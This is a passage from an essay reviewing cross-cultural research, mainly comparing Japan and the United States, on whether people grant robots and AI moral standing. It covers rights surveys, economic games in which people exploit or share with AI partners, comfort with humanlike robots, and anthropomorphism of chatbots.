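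The survey is still the best evidence of a cultural difference. It is large, its questions are about right and wrong, and the difference is in the predicted direction. It shows that Japanese adults disapprove of mistreating robots more than American adults do.

### Surveys about robot rights

Asking about rights removes some of this ambiguity, because a right belongs to the robot and not to its owner. Makoto Nakada of the University of Tsukuba asked about rights in three Asian countries, and published the comparison as *Robots and Privacy in Japanese, Thai and Chinese Cultures* (2012). He gave Japanese respondents two statements, in 2008 (500 people) and again in 2010 (431 people). The Sentience Institute's *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities Appendix*, which summarises the works that Harris and Anthis reviewed, gives the results:

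| Statement, in summary | Agreed in 2008 | Agreed in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Robots should in future have rights similar to those of fetuses or unconscious coma patients | 9.4% | 13.5% |
| People will come to treat robots as objects of affection or consideration, like mountains and rivers, although they have no life | 21.4% | 29.6% |

The second statement is close to the animist idea, and about twice as many people agreed with it, though still fewer than a third. It is also partly a prediction, so a respondent could agree that people will feel this way about robots while thinking those people foolish. The first statement is also hard to interpret, because a respondent who thinks that fetuses have no rights could agree with it and mean that robots should have none either.

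Nakada asked the same questions in China in 2010 and in Thailand in 2012. Chinese respondents seemed the most supportive of robot rights, followed by the Thais and then the Japanese. This does not fit the idea that Japan is exceptionally generous to robots. But agreement with the second statement rose by eight points in Japan in two years, so the timing of the surveys could explain some of the differences. The comparison also includes no Western country, so it cannot show whether Asians are more supportive than Europeans or Americans.

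Comparing his percentages with those from American surveys would not reliably fill that gap. Harris and Anthis found five papers with surveys on whether artificial beings might deserve moral consideration in the future, and agreement ranged from 9.4 to 70 percent. They could not extract a general trend because the surveys differed in nationality, wording and recruitment. One included members of the World Transhumanist Association, who are not typical of the public. Another found that 46 percent of respondents would sign a petition asking the United Nations to set up a working group on the issue, but someone who opposed robot rights could also sign, hoping the group would reject them.

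Answers also depend on which right the question is about. In *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, Lima and colleagues (2020) asked US residents about 11 rights for future AI systems and robots. Respondents opposed most of them but supported a right against cruel treatment and punishment. If one survey asked Americans about voting and another asked Japanese people about cruelty, the Japanese would probably look more generous even if both publics held the same views on robot rights. Support also rose when the researchers gave people information meant to encourage it, such as examples of non-human entities that already have legal personhood.

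These results don't show why people would grant robots a right. Someone may support protection from cruelty because robots might suffer, or because cruel people are dangerous. *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* (2021), a survey of 439 people by researchers in the Netherlands, also asked respondents for their reasons. An international version of this survey would be more informative than another set of national percentages.

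Nomura and two colleagues published a more specialised questionnaire, the Moral Concern for Robots Scale, in 2019. According to the Sentience Institute, one part covers basic moral concern and the other covers concern about psychological harm. They developed the scale with 121 Japanese university students, so their study does not compare countries.

### Sentience and relationships

Researchers can also test the relational claim by examining what people base moral standing on. Jaeger and Bosten (2026), in *The Relation Between Attributions of Mental Capacities and Moral Standing*, recruited 1,255 people through the online platform Toloka in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines. They compared the moral standing participants gave various entities with the mental capacities participants thought those entities had. In all six countries, moral standing was most strongly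 related to perceived sentience. It was less strongly related to perceived agency, meaning the capacity to navigate the world and social relationships.

This counts against a simple version of the cultural claim, in which Westerners look for sentience and people elsewhere look for social ties. If that were right, sentience should have mattered less in Nigeria or India than in Italy, or at least something else should have mattered nearly as much there. But the study compared only mental capacities, so Jecker, Atuire and Ajei could reply that it did not test the relationships they care about, such as being someone's companion for ten years. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because people may credit a being with feelings when they already care about it.

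If the rule holds for robots too, their standing in any country will depend largely on whether people there think robots can feel. The evidence so far suggests that most people think robots feel very little. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), participants rated a range of AI systems, animals and objects. They rated Jennie, a robot dog, as the AI system most capable of experience, but still far below an ant. However, their moral ratings of the AI systems were higher than their ratings of the systems' minds, so perceived sentience may not be the only factor.

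If countries differ in how far people attribute minds to robots, they could still differ in how far people grant robots moral standing. Ikari and colleagues used a questionnaire on anthropomorphism that includes questions about how far the average robot has consciousness and how far a television experiences emotions. Japanese and American averages did not differ. *Imagining Others' Minds*, a paper on children's role play, mentions an earlier study with the same questionnaire in which adults in China and India scored higher than Americans. On this measure, "Asian" attitudes are not uniform, and China and India would be better places than Japan to look for people who attribute minds to machines. But the questionnaire also covers animals, mountains and the wind, so a high total may not come from the items about technology.

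Conversational AI may be changing these beliefs. In the Global Dialogues, a series of international surveys about AI, 36.3 percent of respondents said they had felt that an AI seemed conscious or understanding. But a person who felt understood by a chatbot may not believe that it can suffer or be wronged.

A few studies come closer to examining relationships between people and robots. In a survey of young Koreans that the Sentience Institute summarises, respondents read five fictional scenarios. The researchers interpreted the results as showing that young people support rights mainly when a story centres on a robot's interaction with humans, and less when the robot is independent. This is roughly what a relational account predicts, but the researchers did not test the contrast directly. Nomura and colleagues found that Japanese students who expected more rapport with a robot also showed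 it more moral concern, but varying how relationally the robot behaved did not change those expectations. Each study took place in a single country, so neither can show that relationships matter more to Koreans or Japanese people than to anyone else.

### The missing African data

No published survey appears to be designed to measure whether people in sub-Saharan Africa attribute moral standing to robots, or how they compare with people elsewhere. The nearest substitute is the Nigerian respondents in Jaeger and Bosten's study, but the result concerns what correlates with moral standing in general. It doesn't estimate how many Nigerians think a robot can be wronged, so the descriptive side of the ubuntu claim is still untested.

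Lim and colleagues found that research is concentrated in Japan and the United States, and the gap follows from this. Laboratories tend to recruit people who live nearby, and later researchers have reason to study the same countries because questionnaires already exist in those languages and there are earlier results to compare with. The theoretical literature is almost as concentrated. About two thirds of the works that Harris and Anthis reviewed came from institutions in five countries: the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Australia and Germany.

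The subject may also seem frivolous where other problems are more urgent. Harris and Anthis quote the futurist Sohail Inayatullah, who co-wrote a 1988 article on the rights of robots. Pakistani colleagues mocked him for worrying about robots when people in Pakistan lacked human and economic rights. Some critics in the West have also dismissed robot rights as a first-world problem. People who feel this way may reject robot rights in a survey because they think other problems are more urgent, whatever they think about the moral standing of robots.

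## Behaviour toward artificial agents and tests of why countries differ

People can tell a researcher that hurting robots is wrong without giving anything up. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people in Japan and the United States would give up money to treat an artificial partner fairly.

### Fairness at a price

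The researchers used two standard games from behavioural economics. In the Trust game, the first player can end the game at once, giving both players 30 points, or let the second player decide the outcome. The second player then either shares, giving both 70 points, or takes 100 and leaves the first player with nothing. A second player who shares gives up 30 points, worth ¥60 in Japan, or a little over 50 US cents.

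The second player's decision is the best measure of how people treat a partner. The partner has already taken the risk, so the second player doesn't need to guess what it will do. The two also play only once, so sharing can't earn a favour later. In the other game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same moment, so each has to guess what the other will do. They do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each can earn more by defecting against a partner who cooperates.

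Each of the 600 Japanese participants played one game once, with either a human or an AI. The American figures come from 604 people who had already played the same games for the study that Karpus, Krüger and colleagues published as *Algorithm exploitation* (2021). The AI cooperated as often as human players in the same role had done. The table shows how many people trusted, shared or cooperated:

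| Decision | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner | USA, human partner | USA, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player trusts | 68% | 79% | 74% | 78% |
| Second player shares | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

Americans trusted the AI about as often as Japanese participants did, so they were not especially wary of it. But when the AI had trusted them first, about two thirds of Americans took the money instead of sharing it, compared with a quarter of those who played with a human. Japanese participants in the same position shared with the AI significantly more often (p = .006).

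In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Japanese players treated human and AI partners alike, while Americans cooperated less with the AI. The evidence for this American gap is weaker than for the one in the Trust game. The published p-value of .028 comes from a one-sided test, which can detect a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would give about .055.

After seeing the result, players rated their feelings from 0 to 6. Among those who had exploited a cooperative AI, guilt averaged 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. Americans felt guiltier about exploiting a human (1.5), while Japanese players felt similar guilt whether they had exploited a human or an AI.

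### How far the result holds

To show that two countries differ in how they treat human and AI partners, researchers have to compare the human-AI gaps in the two countries directly, with an interaction test. It is not enough that the gap is significant in one country and non-significant in the other. In the Trust game, Americans' odds of sharing with an AI were 0.17 times their odds of sharing with a human. In Japan the figure was 0.65, nearly four times as high, and this difference is significant (p = .006). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the difference is in the same direction but smaller and far from significant (p = .334, among players who expected their partner to cooperate). The evidence that the countries differ therefore comes mainly from the Trust game, where roughly 280 second players got to make a choice.

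Some of the difference also comes from how people treated humans. The gap between how fairly people treated human and AI partners was 41 points in the United States and 10 in Japan. Of this 31-point difference, 22 points arise because the Japanese were fairer to the AI, and 9 because the Americans were fairer to humans. Earlier studies found little difference between the two countries in cooperation between humans, so those 9 points may be due to chance.

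The safer conclusion from the study is that the Japanese exploited the AI less than the Americans did. It does not show that people in Japan treat AI and humans equally. The sample was so small that Karpus and colleagues calculate they had only a 23 percent chance of detecting a gap of the size they observed in Japan, if it was real. If the true rate of sharing with humans is 66 percent, the rate of sharing with AI could be anywhere from about 39 to 71 percent within their margin of error.

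Differences between the English and Japanese instructions may also have affected the result. In English, players read that the AI "is being developed to be sensitive to outcomes of its decisions", for example by being aware of the points each side could earn. The Japanese version uses a verb that means to mind or care about something. It also says the AI is already conscious of the bonuses and understands that the result depends on both players. Japanese players may therefore have imagined a partner with more of a mind, which could explain some of their fairness and guilt.

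That partner was a computer program without a body. Nobody in the study saw a robot, although LMU's *Philosophy*, a press summary from the Munich university where several of the researchers work, mentions a "well-meaning robot". All the games took place before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and players now may have a very different idea of what an AI is.

The guilt ratings also need careful interpretation. Japanese players who had exploited a partner reported some anger as well, about 1 on average whether the partner was human or AI, while Americans reported almost none (0.1). Few people have reason to be angry about winning, so some Japanese players may have avoided marking zero. Karpus and colleagues reply that Japanese players used the ends of the scale as readily as Americans did when both sides had cooperated. The interaction test largely avoids this problem because it compares guilt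 about AI with guilt about humans within each country. For guilt, the interaction had a p-value of .031, or .072 after adjustment for age, gender, religiosity and knowledge of game theory.

Guilt is still closer to moral standing than anything in the NARS, since people typically feel guilty when they think they have wronged someone. But they also feel guilty about wasting food or skipping the gym. A Japanese player might have been ashamed of being greedy without thinking that the AI had lost anything that mattered to it. Karpus and colleagues suggest that Japanese players may also worry about their reputation, even in front of a machine, or think of some human who benefits from the AI's winnings. The researchers could test these explanations by telling players that the AI's points disappear after the game, and then asking whether they had wronged the AI, themselves or nobody.

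### Tradition or exposure

Karpus and colleagues use "culture" to mean only country of residence, so their study cannot show which feature of Japan explains the difference. In *Cultural differences in people's reactions and applications of robots*, Yam and colleagues describe the main possible explanations. One is the contrast between animist traditions and a Western belief that humans are exceptional, which makes humanlike machines seem threatening. The other is exposure to real and fictional robots, such as Japan's friendly Astro Boy or Hollywood's Terminator. Yam and colleagues acknowledge that most of these mechanisms are untested.

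Yam and co-authors also think that a tradition can shape people who no longer believe in it. They point to research in China, where people from rice-growing and wheat-growing regions still think differently. If they are right, a survey showing that few Japanese people personally hold animist beliefs would not refute the religious explanation, but it would then be hard to say what evidence could refute it.

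In *Cross-Cultural Differences in Comfort with Humanlike Robots*, Castelo and Sarvary (2022) ran three experiments on the threat part of this argument. Participants looked at a picture of a robot and said how creeped out, uneasy and unnerved they would feel with it. The researchers reversed the answers to give a comfort score from 0 to 10.

In the first experiment, Americans were much less comfortable with Nadine, an android with humanlike skin and hair (4.87), than with Kuri, a small robot that looks like a machine (7.20). Japanese participants were also less comfortable with Nadine (5.47) than with Kuri (6.22), but the difference was smaller and not significant. Americans were more comfortable than the Japanese with the machine-like robots. However, the Japanese participants answered in English, so they were not very typical of Japanese people.

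The second experiment used a Japanese questionnaire, and this time Japanese comfort also fell clearly, from 6.97 for Kuri to 5.19 for Nadine. The American drop was about twice as large, from 6.77 to 3.34. These data support the claim that human likeness reduces comfort less among the Japanese than among Americans, but not the stronger claim in the article's summary that it reduces comfort among Americans and not among the Japanese.

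Castelo and Sarvary also measured possible causes in this experiment. Exposure to robots was a poor explanation for the gap in comfort. The Japanese reported seeing robots in the news media less often than the Americans did, and neither media exposure nor personal contact predicted comfort. Seeing robots as lifelike did predict comfort, and the Japanese saw them as slightly more lifelike (2.56 against 2.23, on a scale from 1 to 5). But Americans remained about 0.8 points less comfortable after adjustment for this and the other measures, so lifelikeness explains at most part of the gap. Castelo and Sarvary note that answers to the lifelikeness questions also tend to correlate with how much people like a robot. The questions may therefore predict comfort partly because they measure something similar.

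The last experiment is the most relevant to moral standing. Participants saw Pepper, a humanoid service robot, and read either that it could understand and express emotions or that it could not. Emotions made Americans less comfortable (5.86 against 6.78) and the Japanese slightly more so (5.64 against 5.02). Participants also rated how far robots have a mind, a soul and consciousness, from 0 to 10:

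| Robots have... | Japan | USA |
|---|---|---|
| a mind | 2.97 | 2.25 |
| a soul | 2.93 | 0.71 |
| consciousness | 3.24 | 1.38 |

The difference over souls is large and fits the animist account. But the Japanese averages are well below the middle of the scale, so the typical Japanese participant doubted that robots have souls, and the typical American dismissed the idea. Belief in robot minds was also only weakly related to comfort with the emotional Pepper, with a correlation of .25 in Japan (about 6 percent of the variation) and .08 in the United States. Four fifths of the Japanese participants were women, compared with fewer than half of the Americans, although the researchers adjusted the comfort results for gender.

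### What animism predicts

These ratings are comparable only if "mind" and "soul" mean the same thing in both countries. Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2022) give a reason to doubt this in *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks*. In their second experiment, 153 people from Korea and Japan and 160 from Germany and the United States looked at 13 scenes with iCub, a childlike humanoid robot. For each scene, they rated a mechanical description, such as "iCub is scanning the environment", and a mental one, such as "iCub is interested in these objects". They also placed the robot's action on a line between drawings of a robot and a human.

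Westerners who scored higher on animism tended to place the robot closer to the human, while East Asians who scored higher tended to prefer the mental descriptions. The model explained about 13 percent of the variation in human likeness among Westerners but almost none (0.2 percent) among East Asians. For mental descriptions, it explained 3.5 percent among Westerners and 12 percent among East Asians. Spatola and colleagues conclude that when asked whether a robot has a mind, Westerners take the question to mean something like how human the robot is, while East Asians take it to mean whether the robot can think and feel.

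The survey by Ikari and colleagues left out statements about divinity in nature. In their experiment, Spatola and colleagues included such statements, which were close to Shinto belief and described spirits living in the sea and the mountains. East Asians scored higher, but the effect size was only about 0.24. This difference in animism seems too small to produce most of the difference in disapproval of mistreating robots, unless animism has a far stronger effect than Ikari and colleagues found.

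### Chatbots and the rival explanation

A team of psychologists in Canada compared animism, anthropomorphism and exposure directly. They first asked 675 students at a Canadian university how much they would enjoy a warm conversation with a friend, a stranger or a chatbot. Students of East Asian and European descent both preferred the friend, but those of East Asian descent preferred the friend over the chatbot much less strongly (effect size 1.60) than those of European descent did (2.85). The two groups did not differ in animism. Students of East Asian descent who were born outside Canada expected to enjoy the chatbot slightly more than those born there, as one would expect if growing up in Canada changes attitudes.

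The psychologists then questioned 360 Americans, 310 Japanese and 314 Chinese people. Chinese respondents expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more than talking to a stranger, while Americans expected the opposite. Japanese respondents were also keener on the chatbot than Americans were. But when they read about someone else who had bonded with a chatbot rather than a human, their approval fell about as much as Americans' did, while Chinese respondents' approval barely fell.

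Exposure to advanced technology does not explain the Japanese result, because Japanese and American respondents reported about the same amount. Chinese respondents reported more, but the tendency to anthropomorphise technology still accounted for part of their enthusiasm after adjustment for exposure. This analysis is better evidence than a comparison of national averages, but a single question about "advanced technology" measures exposure crudely, and people may start to see chatbots as humanlike because they enjoy using them. People can also want to chat with a machine while thinking of it as entertainment.

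The contrast between East and West looks less convincing when more countries are compared. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 people in ten countries talked to a chatbot in their own language for about four minutes, then rated it from 1 (completely machine-like) to 5 (completely humanlike). The average was 3.98 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea, an effect size close to 0.6.

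Japan is in the same group as Germany, which counts against the idea that Shinto or Buddhism makes people see machines as humanlike. All four countries in the lower group are rich, so wealth, or something that goes with it, separates the groups better than religion does. The researchers noticed the grouping only after they had the data, and most countries had only 100 participants, so other samples need to confirm it. People who used AI often did not differ from those who rarely did, which again counts against exposure as an explanation.

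Such ratings may reveal little about moral standing. In the same study, three quarters of the participants rated the chatbot as conscious to some degree. But when Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked in an open question what had made it seem human or not, people mostly wrote about the flow of the conversation, how well it understood them and how fast it replied. Fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness, and the same was true of souls and morality. Many who rated the chatbot as conscious may have meant only that it was responsive.

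### Blaming robots

Karpus and colleagues suggest that the Japanese may be more likely to see robots as having moral standing, partly because Komatsu and colleagues found them more willing to judge robots morally. In that study, 18.7 percent of Japanese participants and 25.1 percent of Americans refused to judge a robot morally, some because it was only a machine. Both nationalities blamed a robot more than a human for failing to sacrifice one miner to save four. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, asked 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany about a human or AI pilot who bombs surrendering soldiers. People in all three countries held the AI less responsible than the human, and this gap did not differ significantly between countries (p = .088). But these judgments concern moral agency, and someone could blame an AI pilot for killing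 the soldiers without thinking it wrong to scrap the AI.
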